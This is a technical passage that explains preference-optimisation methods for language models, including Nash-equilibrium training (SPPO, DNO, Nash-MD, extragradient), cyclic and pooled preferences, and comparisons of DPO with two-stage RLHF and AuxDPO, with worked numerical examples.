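### The game between two policies

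The mixed policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose as a replacement for reward maximisation. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y|x) π′(y′|x) P(y ≻ y′|x)

The two payoffs always add up to 1. The solution is the policy with the best result against its worst opponent:

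π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Because the game is the same for both players, this policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If one response beats every other response more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that response.

The game needs a preference model instead of a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response a rater would prefer. Developers train it with cross-entropy on the same comparisons. It can represent a cycle because it does not have to give each response a single score. Munos and colleagues add that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference model's predictions don't depend on which pairs the developers collected, whereas those of a misspecified reward model do.

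A KL penalty can be added for both players. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref)

and this version has exactly one equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write it as a policy that satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/β)

This is the familiar exponential formula, with a response's win rate against the policy itself as its reward. IPO has the same formula with a fixed comparison distribution. Here the distribution changes with the policy, so the equation has π\* on both sides and has to be solved by repeated updates. With a uniform reference policy, the solutions for the example are:

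| β | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.165 | 0.318 |
| 0.01 | 0.459 | 0.112 | 0.429 |
| No penalty | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

### SPPO

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, turns the game into a regression loss. It starts from multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for games. In each round, the algorithm raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy π_t:

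π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t|x)) / Z_t(x)

Here η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log [π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η P(y ≻ π_t|x) − log Z_t(x)

DPO removes the normalising constant by subtracting one response's equation from another's. Wu and colleagues keep the equation for single responses and replace log Z_t with η/2, on the grounds that the average win rate of a policy against itself is ½. In the example with a uniform policy and η = 1, the exact value of log Z_t is 0.503, so the approximation is close. The loss is the squared error:

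L = E[(log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η (P(y ≻ π_t|x) − ½))²]

with y drawn from π_t. A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, one that wins less than half the time becomes less likely, and one that wins exactly half the time keeps its probability.

To estimate the win rates, the program samples several responses to each prompt and has a preference model compare them. As in REBEL, the previous policy replaces π_ref in each round.

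For a single pair with a certain label, and with a and b for the log-ratios of the winner and the loser divided by η, the SPPO loss is

L = (a − ½)² + (b + ½)²

IPO's loss is at its minimum whenever a exceeds b by 1, even if they are −2 and −3. SPPO sets a target for each, so the winner has to become more likely in absolute terms.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Mistral's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 11 points to 28.5%. This shows that the loss trains a good model, but not that handling cyclic preferences caused the improvement, because the benchmark compares every model with the same opponent.

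### DNO

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) uses the same update but keeps DPO's pairwise form. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, define the reward in each round as the win rate against the current policy, r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t). For two responses y₁ and y₂, let

z = σ(r_t(y₁) − r_t(y₂))

and let ẑ be DPO's predicted probability that y₁ beats y₂, with π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as β. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

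L = −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)

It is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by r_t(y₁) − r_t(y₂), which is what the multiplicative-weights update requires.

Rosset and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. They sampled several responses from the current policy, added one from GPT-4, and had GPT-4 rank them all. They kept only pairs with a large difference in win rate and trained on those with the ordinary DPO loss, again with the previous policy as the reference. This sets z to 1, although z cannot exceed σ(1) = 0.731 because two win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and compensate with a larger β and the filter on pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2, but this figure is not directly comparable with SPPO's because the training data included GPT-4's answers.

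A loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model can help to find an equilibrium of cyclic preferences. Suppose that the policy already gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, and that the training pairs are drawn at random from it. Every response then has an average win rate of ½, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal and DPO leaves the policy unchanged. No fixed reward leads to this policy, but training can at least settle there if the reward is refitted in every round to the policy's own responses. This argument requires randomly sampled pairs, which DNO's filter does not provide.

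Rosset and colleagues also prove that an exact update always produces a policy that beats its predecessor:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η

They call this monotonic improvement, but with cyclic preferences the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because each policy can beat the one before it and the sequence can still return to the first policy. For example, if Z is preferred to X, Y to Z, and X to Y, then a policy that always answers X loses to one that always answers Z, which loses to one that always answers Y, which loses to the original policy.

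### Whether the last policy converges

SPPO's basic guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. After T rounds with a step size proportional to 1/√T, any opponent's advantage over this average is at most proportional to 1/√T. To use the average, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each response. Developers would rather deploy the final policy, but it may not converge.

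In the example it moves away from the equilibrium. Write A_t(y) for P(y ≻ π_t) − ½. Under one round of multiplicative weights, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy changes by

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π\*‖π_t) = log E_{π_t}[exp(η A_t(y))]

because every response wins exactly half the time against π\*, which makes the average of A_t under π\* zero. The average of A_t under π_t is zero too, since a policy wins half the time against itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. From a uniform start with η = 1, the divergence rises from 0.134 to 0.137 in the first round, and it keeps rising. The policies circle the equilibrium on a widening path, while their average approaches it if the steps are small enough.

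A KL penalty in the game can stop the circling. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, first moves the current policy slightly towards the reference policy:

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

It then updates from this mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̃_t))

With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the last policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T updates. At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. This is a worst-case bound, so training may well be faster.

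*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) improves on this by adding a separate pull towards a reference policy, the "magnet". Each step shrinks the distance to the regularised equilibrium by at least a constant factor. Once the policy reaches that equilibrium, it becomes the new magnet and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence of policies converges to the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty, but they give no rate for this convergence.

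Zhou and colleagues use an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the win rates at the trial policy, and uses them to update the policy from before the trial step. This counteracts the circling. Each update shrinks the distance to the regularised equilibrium by a factor of 1 − ηβ, and errors in the estimated win rates add only a constant. With a small enough β, the last policy comes within any chosen margin ε of the original equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε.

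These proofs treat the probability of each response as a separate parameter. The guarantee for the extragradient method requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 0.14 in the example with β = 0.1, but a language model has so many possible responses that the limit is close to zero and the guarantee is of no practical use. The exact method also needs pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

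*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies whose responses share parameters, as in a neural network. It shows that the simplest self-play policy gradient has the same gradients as IPO on freshly sampled pairs, apart from scaling and clipping. Its last policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its parameters. With a weaker penalty, training may be unstable. A proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, removes this requirement on the KL penalty. The proofs still assume that the policy class is regular enough for gradient steps not to get stuck.

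| Method | Which policy converges | To which equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, DNO | The average | Original |
| Nash-MD | The last | Regularised |
| Magnetic | The last | Regularised, then original with no stated rate |
| Extragradient | The last | Regularised, and close to the original at small β |
| Proximal-point | The last, with shared parameters | Regularised |

Experimental results do not closely match this order. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with six methods, treating another model's preferences as the ground truth. The extragradient method won 77% of comparisons with the reference policy. Nash-MD, the magnetic method and plain mirror descent all won between 70% and 73%, even though plain mirror descent, which is similar to multiplicative weights, has no guarantee for the last policy. A different implementation of Nash-MD won only 55%, so how an update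 was implemented mattered more than its guarantee.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the same game to image generators. They use a DPO-style logistic loss that measures the policy's changes against both the original model and the previous policy. They report better results than earlier preference methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

### When groups want different things

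Disagreement can make a single reward misleading even without a cycle. If every pair appears equally often in the pooled data, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. This happens because the fit makes each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher reward means more expected wins. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for preference learning from mixed populations.

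Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses K, L, M and the other 40% rank them L, M, K. K beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so the Nash equilibrium is always to answer K. L has the highest average win rate because it beats M every time. The fitted rewards of K, L and M are 1.24, 1.55 and 0, so maximising reward selects L. It would select K if the data did not include M, even though nobody ranks M first.

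K is the favourite of 60% of people but the last choice of everyone else, while L is everyone's first or second choice. The equilibrium selects K, the majority's favourite, but that is not obviously a better answer than L, the compromise that the average win rate favours.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than reward maximisation does. In their example, there are three kinds of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first always choose y₂ over y₁, the second y₁ over y₃, and the third y₃ over y₂. If the three kinds are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. If the first kind make up 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.338 for y₁, 0.338 for y₂ and 0.323 for y₃. Maximising reward produces only y₁ in this case, and only y₂ if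 the first kind are slightly more common than the others.

This jump depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The fitted rewards in the example are only about 0.01, −0.01 and 0, so with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. In practice, a single reward would produce the all-or-nothing policy that Munos and colleagues warn about only if β were very small.

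Direct alignment pools people's preferences, as reward modelling does. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response S to T by 5 units of utility, the other 40% prefer T to S by 20, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. S then wins 59.6% of the pooled comparisons, so DPO fits an implicit reward gap of 0.39. Everyone here has a strong preference, but a gap this small would normally mean that people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the model answers S 59.6% of the time, to both groups. If the prompt indicated which group was asking, the model could learn to answer each group differently, and much of the conflict would disappear.

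The loss in welfare can be large. If people's utilities are comparable, and each person's less preferred response is worth zero, always answering S gives an average utility of 0.6 × 5 = 3, while always answering T gives 0.4 × 20 = 8. Reward maximisation without a penalty and the Nash equilibrium both choose S, because S wins the majority of comparisons. Social choice theorists measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility a method obtains. In this example the ratio is 2.7. If the minority valued T at 200 instead of 20, the ratio would be 27, but the comparisons would hardly change. Detecting this difference in strength of preference would require another kind of label, such as the hypothetical payments of Whitfill and Slocum.

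### The case for keeping one reward

A single reward is much easier to use. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of a reward model, while comparing them all in pairs takes 120 runs of a preference model. PPO and GRPO also work directly with scores. A single reward has a statistical advantage too. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric choice model with a concave log-likelihood can represent cycles. Concavity ensures that fitting the model cannot get stuck at a poor local solution, so a model that allows cycles gives up this protection. That matters less for a neural reward model, whose log-likelihood is not concave in its parameters anyway.

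Preferences can fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. In the example with X, Y and Z, the log-odds are 2.20 for X over Y, 2.20 for Y over Z and 0.41 for Z over X. They split into rewards spaced 0.60 apart and a cyclic part that adds 1.60 to each of these log-odds. If the cyclic part were only 1, raters would prefer X to Y and Y to Z 83% of the time, and X to Z 55% of the time. No reward would fit these preferences exactly, but X would beat both of the others, so reward maximisation and the Nash equilibrium would both select X. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) makes the general point that a cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the ranking.

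There is little direct evidence of how often raters' preferences between language-model responses are cyclic. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests whether its preference model can represent cycles, using four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. The researchers constructed these cycles from scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, switching from one quality to another between pairs, so the tests don't show whether raters produce cycles.

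Zhou and colleagues describe their results as non-transitive because the magnetic method beat the reference policy by a smaller margin than Nash-MD did, but beat Nash-MD head to head. All three results still fit a single ranking, with the magnetic method first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy last, so they do not form a cycle.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarisation models with one another, using PaLM 2 as the judge, and their results contain a cycle. The model trained by ordinary RLHF beat a self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat an averaged model 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. One version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other models, so the cycle did not affect which model was best. These comparisons are between whole models, averaged over many prompts, and cycles between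 individual responses may be stronger.

Preference cycles may also come from the judge. Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's apparently incoherent choices can result from pooling several coherent orderings. In that case, the cycle reflects disagreement within one judge, and identifying which ordering applies to a given prompt might help more than computing an equilibrium between them.

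## How limited capacity and data separate the two approaches

DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies even when a single reward explains every rater's choices. With unlimited comparisons and exact training, they are guaranteed to share an optimum if the policy class contains it and the reward model can represent the true reward. Real models and datasets often fall short of these conditions, and limited capacity and data affect the two methods differently. Wills and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in DPO. A larger model reduces the error from limited capacity, and more data reduces the error from a finite sample, but neither helps with preferences that no reward can reproduce.

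### DPO as a weighted projection

Every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so a restricted set of policies can express only a restricted set of rewards. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO chooses from this set the reward r̂ that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under r̂)

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times raters compared the pair. They call this a projection, because DPO replaces the true reward with the nearest one that the policy can express. As with a reward model that cannot fit the preferences, the weights n affect the result only when the policy cannot express the true reward.

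Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the policy is uniform and the expected reward is 2. Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards of the three responses are βθ, −βθ and 0. Responses 1 and 2 should both rank above response 3, but raising θ favours response 1 at the expense of response 2, and lowering it does the opposite.

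Suppose β = 10 and raters compare only responses 1 and 3. The true reward gap between these responses is 1 and the implicit gap is 10θ, so DPO converges to θ = 0.1. The probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and expected reward falls to 1.968. The policy predicts the raters' choices perfectly, but it could raise response 1 above response 3 only by making response 2, the best of the three, less likely.

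Other mixes of pairs give other policies, even with unlimited labels for each pair. J is the penalised objective, which equals 2 at the start:

| Pairs in the data | θ under DPO | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 with 3 | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| 1 with 3 ten times as often as each other pair | 0.040 | 1.987 | 1.982 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
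| Only 2 with 3 | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |

In the last row, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far. Its expected reward is the highest in the table, but the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

### The natural-gradient step of RLHF

The second stage of RLHF maximises J over the same one-parameter policies. Near the starting point, expected reward is approximately 2 + gθ and the KL divergence is approximately ½Fθ². Here g is the gradient of expected reward, and F is the Fisher information, the average square of the derivative of log π. The best θ is then

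θ = g / (βF)

At the start, the derivatives of log π for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0. This gives g = (2 − 3 + 0)/3 = −1/3 and F = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, so θ = −0.05 (the exact optimum is −0.053) and expected reward rises to 2.017. This is a natural-gradient step, which divides by F so that the step size depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, not how much its parameters change.

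RLHF moves θ in the right direction because its gradient accounts for how changing θ affects the policy's own output. A small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged, so it lowers expected reward. DPO's loss measures only how well the implicit rewards match the comparisons in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with an accurate reward cannot reduce expected reward below that of the reference policy, whatever the policy class. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy with a higher J must have at least as high an expected reward.

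The comparison assumes that the reward model has learned the reward of response 2. If raters compared only responses 1 and 3, the data would not determine that reward. A reward model that placed response 2 halfway between the other two would lead RLHF to θ = 0.025 and an expected reward of 1.992, which is also worse than no training. RLHF needs enough comparisons to connect response 2 to the others. Once there are enough labels, how the comparisons are divided among the pairs no longer affects RLHF, though it affects DPO even with unlimited labels.

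### AuxDPO

Many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. In the example, only the gap between responses 1 and 2 affects the natural-gradient step, so rewards of 2, 3 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The policy can express the latter, with θ = −0.05. Gopalan and colleagues use this in AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data:

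L = −log σ(r̂_w + δ_w − r̂_l − δ_l)

The values of δ have to satisfy

E_ref[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0

which means that adding δ to the reward would not change the RLHF step. In the example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. With θ = −0.05 and δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the sums are exactly 2, 3 and 1. They fit every comparison, however often each pair appears. The finished policy does not use δ.

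In a simulation of this example with the second mix of pairs in the table, DPO reduced expected reward to 1.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.199. The simulation used β = 1, but AuxDPO's derivation is accurate only when β is large. At β = 1, AuxDPO stopped at θ = −0.5, short of the best θ of about −1, which gives an expected reward of 2.42.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They mainly measured accuracy by how often a model scored the preferred response above a rejected one. On the RewardBench 2 test set, training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback improved this accuracy by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO, relative to its accuracy before training. These gains are in ranking given responses and don't show that the model writes better ones.

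A second test did check the model's own answers, using MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The figures are the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. DPOP is a variant of DPO with an extra term that favours a high probability for the preferred response.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
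| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO did best in both columns. It was designed to come closer to two-stage RLHF, but the experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether it does.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the mechanism in the theory. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the training data has responses, so the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. If so, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and enforcing it exactly would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the condition only approximately within each batch, and add a term that keeps δ away from zero. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when they trained only a small part of the model, which fits the theory more closely. AuxDPO needs more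 memory too. It used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs in their 8-billion-parameter runs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### Four combinations of reward model and policy

The example has an adequate reward model and an inadequate policy. Shi and colleagues work out all four combinations, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They judge each method by the value of J that its policy reaches under the true reward:

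| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π\* | Both methods reach the maximum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The proofs use an example with the same one-parameter policy, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so that responses 1 and 2 are equally good. If all three pairs are equally common and β = 0.1, comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push θ up and those of response 2 with response 3 push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at the uniform policy, where J is 0.67. RLHF uses a reward that is lower for response 3. This policy can avoid response 3 only by almost always giving response 1 or almost always giving response 2, and either choice raises J to 0.89. An unrestricted policy would divide its answers between responses 1 and 2 and reach 0.96.

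RLHF's advantage here depends on exact optimisation. The expected policy gradient is zero at the uniform policy by symmetry, so a real training run that starts there would move away only because of sampling noise.

If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, but the reward model must set the reward of response 3 halfway between those of the other two, the best fit to the comparisons makes all three rewards equal. RLHF then returns the reference policy, with a J of 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

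When both the reward model and the policy are inadequate, the two methods give the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's implicit reward. Both then fit the same function to the comparisons, and the DPO policy is already the best policy for that function. Otherwise, either method can win. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward model can represent only one function, which wrongly ranks response 1 above response 3 and response 3 above response 2. RLHF still beats DPO, with a J of 0.73 against 0.67, because the mistake pushes the policy away from the uniform distribution. In another construction, DPO wins, but by less than 0.00001. These proofs show what is possible but not how large the differences are in practice.

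Repeating DPO with fresh responses from the current policy helps in some of these cases, but not in a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, because the symmetry remains. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and θ limited to the range from −2 to 2, ordinary DPO settles at θ = 0.76, with an expected reward of 15.8. The online version reaches θ = 2, with an expected reward of 21.0. Its θ rises further because response 2 becomes rare, which leaves fewer of the comparisons between responses 2 and 3 that had kept θ low.

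Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using another GPT-2 model's harmlessness score as the true reward. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model.

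Even with a perfect reward and a fully trainable policy, RLHF outperformed online DPO once the rewards were multiplied by 4. Online DPO's objective approximates J well only while the gaps between true and implicit rewards are small, because the logistic function is nearly linear only over short intervals.

In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward instead of learning one from comparisons. These runs therefore test whether RLHF optimises a perfect reward well, which is easier than also having to learn the reward. The models were also small, and each experiment had only three repetitions.

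### Why the policy has more to learn than the reward model

A policy can be inadequate even when a reward model of the same size is not. The reward model scores a finished response, but the policy must choose each token before it knows what will follow. Shi and colleagues write the optimal choice of token as

π\*(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) exp(q\*(y_t)/β)

where q\* is a token-level value function, which measures how good it is to write this token at this point. For the last token, q\* is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

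q\*(y_t) = β log E_ref[exp(q\*(y_{t+1})/β)]

with the average taken over the next tokens that the reference policy might write. The value of a token therefore depends on the reward and on the reference policy's habits.

Take responses of two tokens with β = 1. The reward is 2 if the second token is correct and 0 if it is not, and the first token, a or b, does not affect the reward at all. Suppose that the reference policy writes a correct second token 90% of the time after a, but only 10% of the time after b. Then

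q\*(a) = log(0.9e² + 0.1) = 1.91  and  q\*(b) = log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49

so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a against b by 4.1. The reward model needs only one rule, to check the second token. The policy also needs a preference for a, which appears nowhere in the reward and would change if the reference policy changed.

The final policy in two-stage RLHF needs the same preference, but developers can generate as many responses as their budget allows and score them with the reward model. DPO has to infer q\* from a limited number of human comparisons.

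Shi and colleagues suggest this is why a small reward model can give acceptable results while the policy cannot be too small. InstructGPT had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a policy of up to 175 billion parameters.

### How many comparisons each method needs

A more complicated target usually takes more data to learn, even for a model that can represent it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, with k much smaller than d. The error is the average squared mistake in the reward gaps between compared responses. With n comparisons, it is of order

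k log d / n for an explicit reward model  and  d / n for DPO

Reward-model training can search for a solution that uses only a few features, but DPO cannot, because the value of the first token mixes the reward with the reference policy's probabilities and may depend on all d features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the reward model would need roughly one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring the constants in the two bounds.

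The advantage could be much smaller in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If a model uses 5% of 4,096 features, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.4.

The result also depends on how the reward model is trained. The k log d / n error comes from a method that searches for the best solution with at most k features, which is generally too slow for large problems. A faster method, which penalises the sum of the absolute parameter values, has an error bound of order √(k log d / n). The proof that DPO cannot do better than d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², and at that size √(k log d / n) is larger than d/n. The theorem therefore does not show that a practical reward model beats DPO. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, and the proof covers only two-token responses.

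Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. They ran the experiment with labels for which response was better overall and again with labels for which was safer. With both sets of labels, the explicit reward model learned more accurately than DPO as the number of comparisons fell. Both versions started from the same model and used the same training settings, so model size does not explain the difference.

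A small error in fitting the comparisons can affect many decisions. Wills and colleagues prove that if DPO's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by e, its contextual preference accuracy is at most √(2e) below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points. This worst case arises when many pairs are nearly tied.

### How well the two kinds of reward generalise

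A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, but apparently not a very good one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared this implicit reward with explicit rewards on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found it consistently worse.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls it puzzling that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, because the two can share the same language model, training data and loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities the language model assigns to the response's individual tokens. The paper concludes, from theory and experiments, that implicit reward models rely more on superficial features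 of the wording.

Suppose a model has been trained to prefer "The meeting is on Tuesday" to a wrong answer. "They will meet on Tuesday" means the same thing and may have a similar internal representation, so an explicit reward model is likely to score it well too. The implicit reward depends on whether training also raised the probability of "They", "will" and "meet", which it may not have done. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit ones, both when the wording changes and on new examples similar to the training data.

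These results concern how accurately a model scores responses. A policy with a poor implicit reward may still write good responses if most of its scoring errors are on text it would never produce. But developers who use a DPO model to score new responses, for example to select further training data, can expect more errors than with an explicit reward model.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

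Two-stage methods, which train a reward model first, tend to do better in practice than methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. This may seem strange, because the reward model learns about raters' preferences only from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Responses that the policy generates add no information about the raters either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ask why two-stage methods still do better.

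Under idealised conditions, two-stage RLHF and direct training provably have the same optima. The conditions are that the reward model can represent exactly the functions that policies can express as implicit rewards, and that optimisation is exact. (The version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the optimum.) The result holds for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible responses. Direct training projects the data onto the set of policies. Two-stage RLHF first projects the data onto the set of rewards and then projects the result onto the set of policies, but this extra step does not change the optima when the two sets match.

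Sampling from the policy does not help by itself. Swamy and colleagues show this with a version of SPIN, a method that treats human-written responses as winners and the model's own responses as losers. If the loss is linear, its average gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning, because the model's own responses contribute only the average of ∇log π, which is zero.

To investigate why the two approaches differ, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both approaches, so the choice between DPO and PPO could not explain any difference. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had only one extra linear layer. They report evidence against three explanations: that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, that sampling makes optimisation easier,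 and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. However, they cannot rule out some contribution from each.

Their favoured explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a response is easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. If good responses follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn the rule from a modest number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well under this rule, which excludes many policies that fit the comparisons equally well but follow no simple rule. Direct training has to choose among all of these policies using the comparisons alone. For example, the reward is simple in the two-token task of Shi and colleagues, but the policy is not.

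This explanation is compatible with the equivalence proof only if training favours simple functions. A large reward model can also represent complicated rules, and if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, their exact optima are the same. The advantage must then come from which functions training finds when data is limited or when it has not reached the optimum. If the explanation is right, a separate reward model should help less on tasks where judging a response is about as hard as writing one.

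## Fixed datasets and freshly sampled responses

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change both the form of the loss and the source of the responses. These can vary separately, because the DPO loss also works on response pairs freshly sampled from the current policy.

| Method | Responses in the loss | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | Fixed comparisons |
| Two-stage RLHF | Fresh at every step | Reward model fitted to fixed comparisons |
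| Iterative DPO | Fresh pairs in every round | New comparisons in every round |
| Online DPO | Fresh pairs at every step | New comparisons at every step |
| HyPO | Fixed pairs plus fresh single responses | Fixed comparisons, none for the fresh responses |

The new comparisons in iterative and online DPO can come from people, a language model or a reward model.

### Coverage

The DPO loss gives no direct signal about responses outside the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The reference policy produces two responses with probability 0.5 each and never produces a third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that produces the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the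 time has the same loss as one that always produces the first. PPO would avoid the third response because producing it would make the KL penalty infinite.

Coverage describes how well the dataset represents the responses that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest value of

π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

where μ is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. Suppose that μ is the reference policy in the sky example. A policy that always answers C has a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, and no policy has a higher one. Adding the nonsensical response D, with a reference probability of 0.001, raises the maximum to 1,000.

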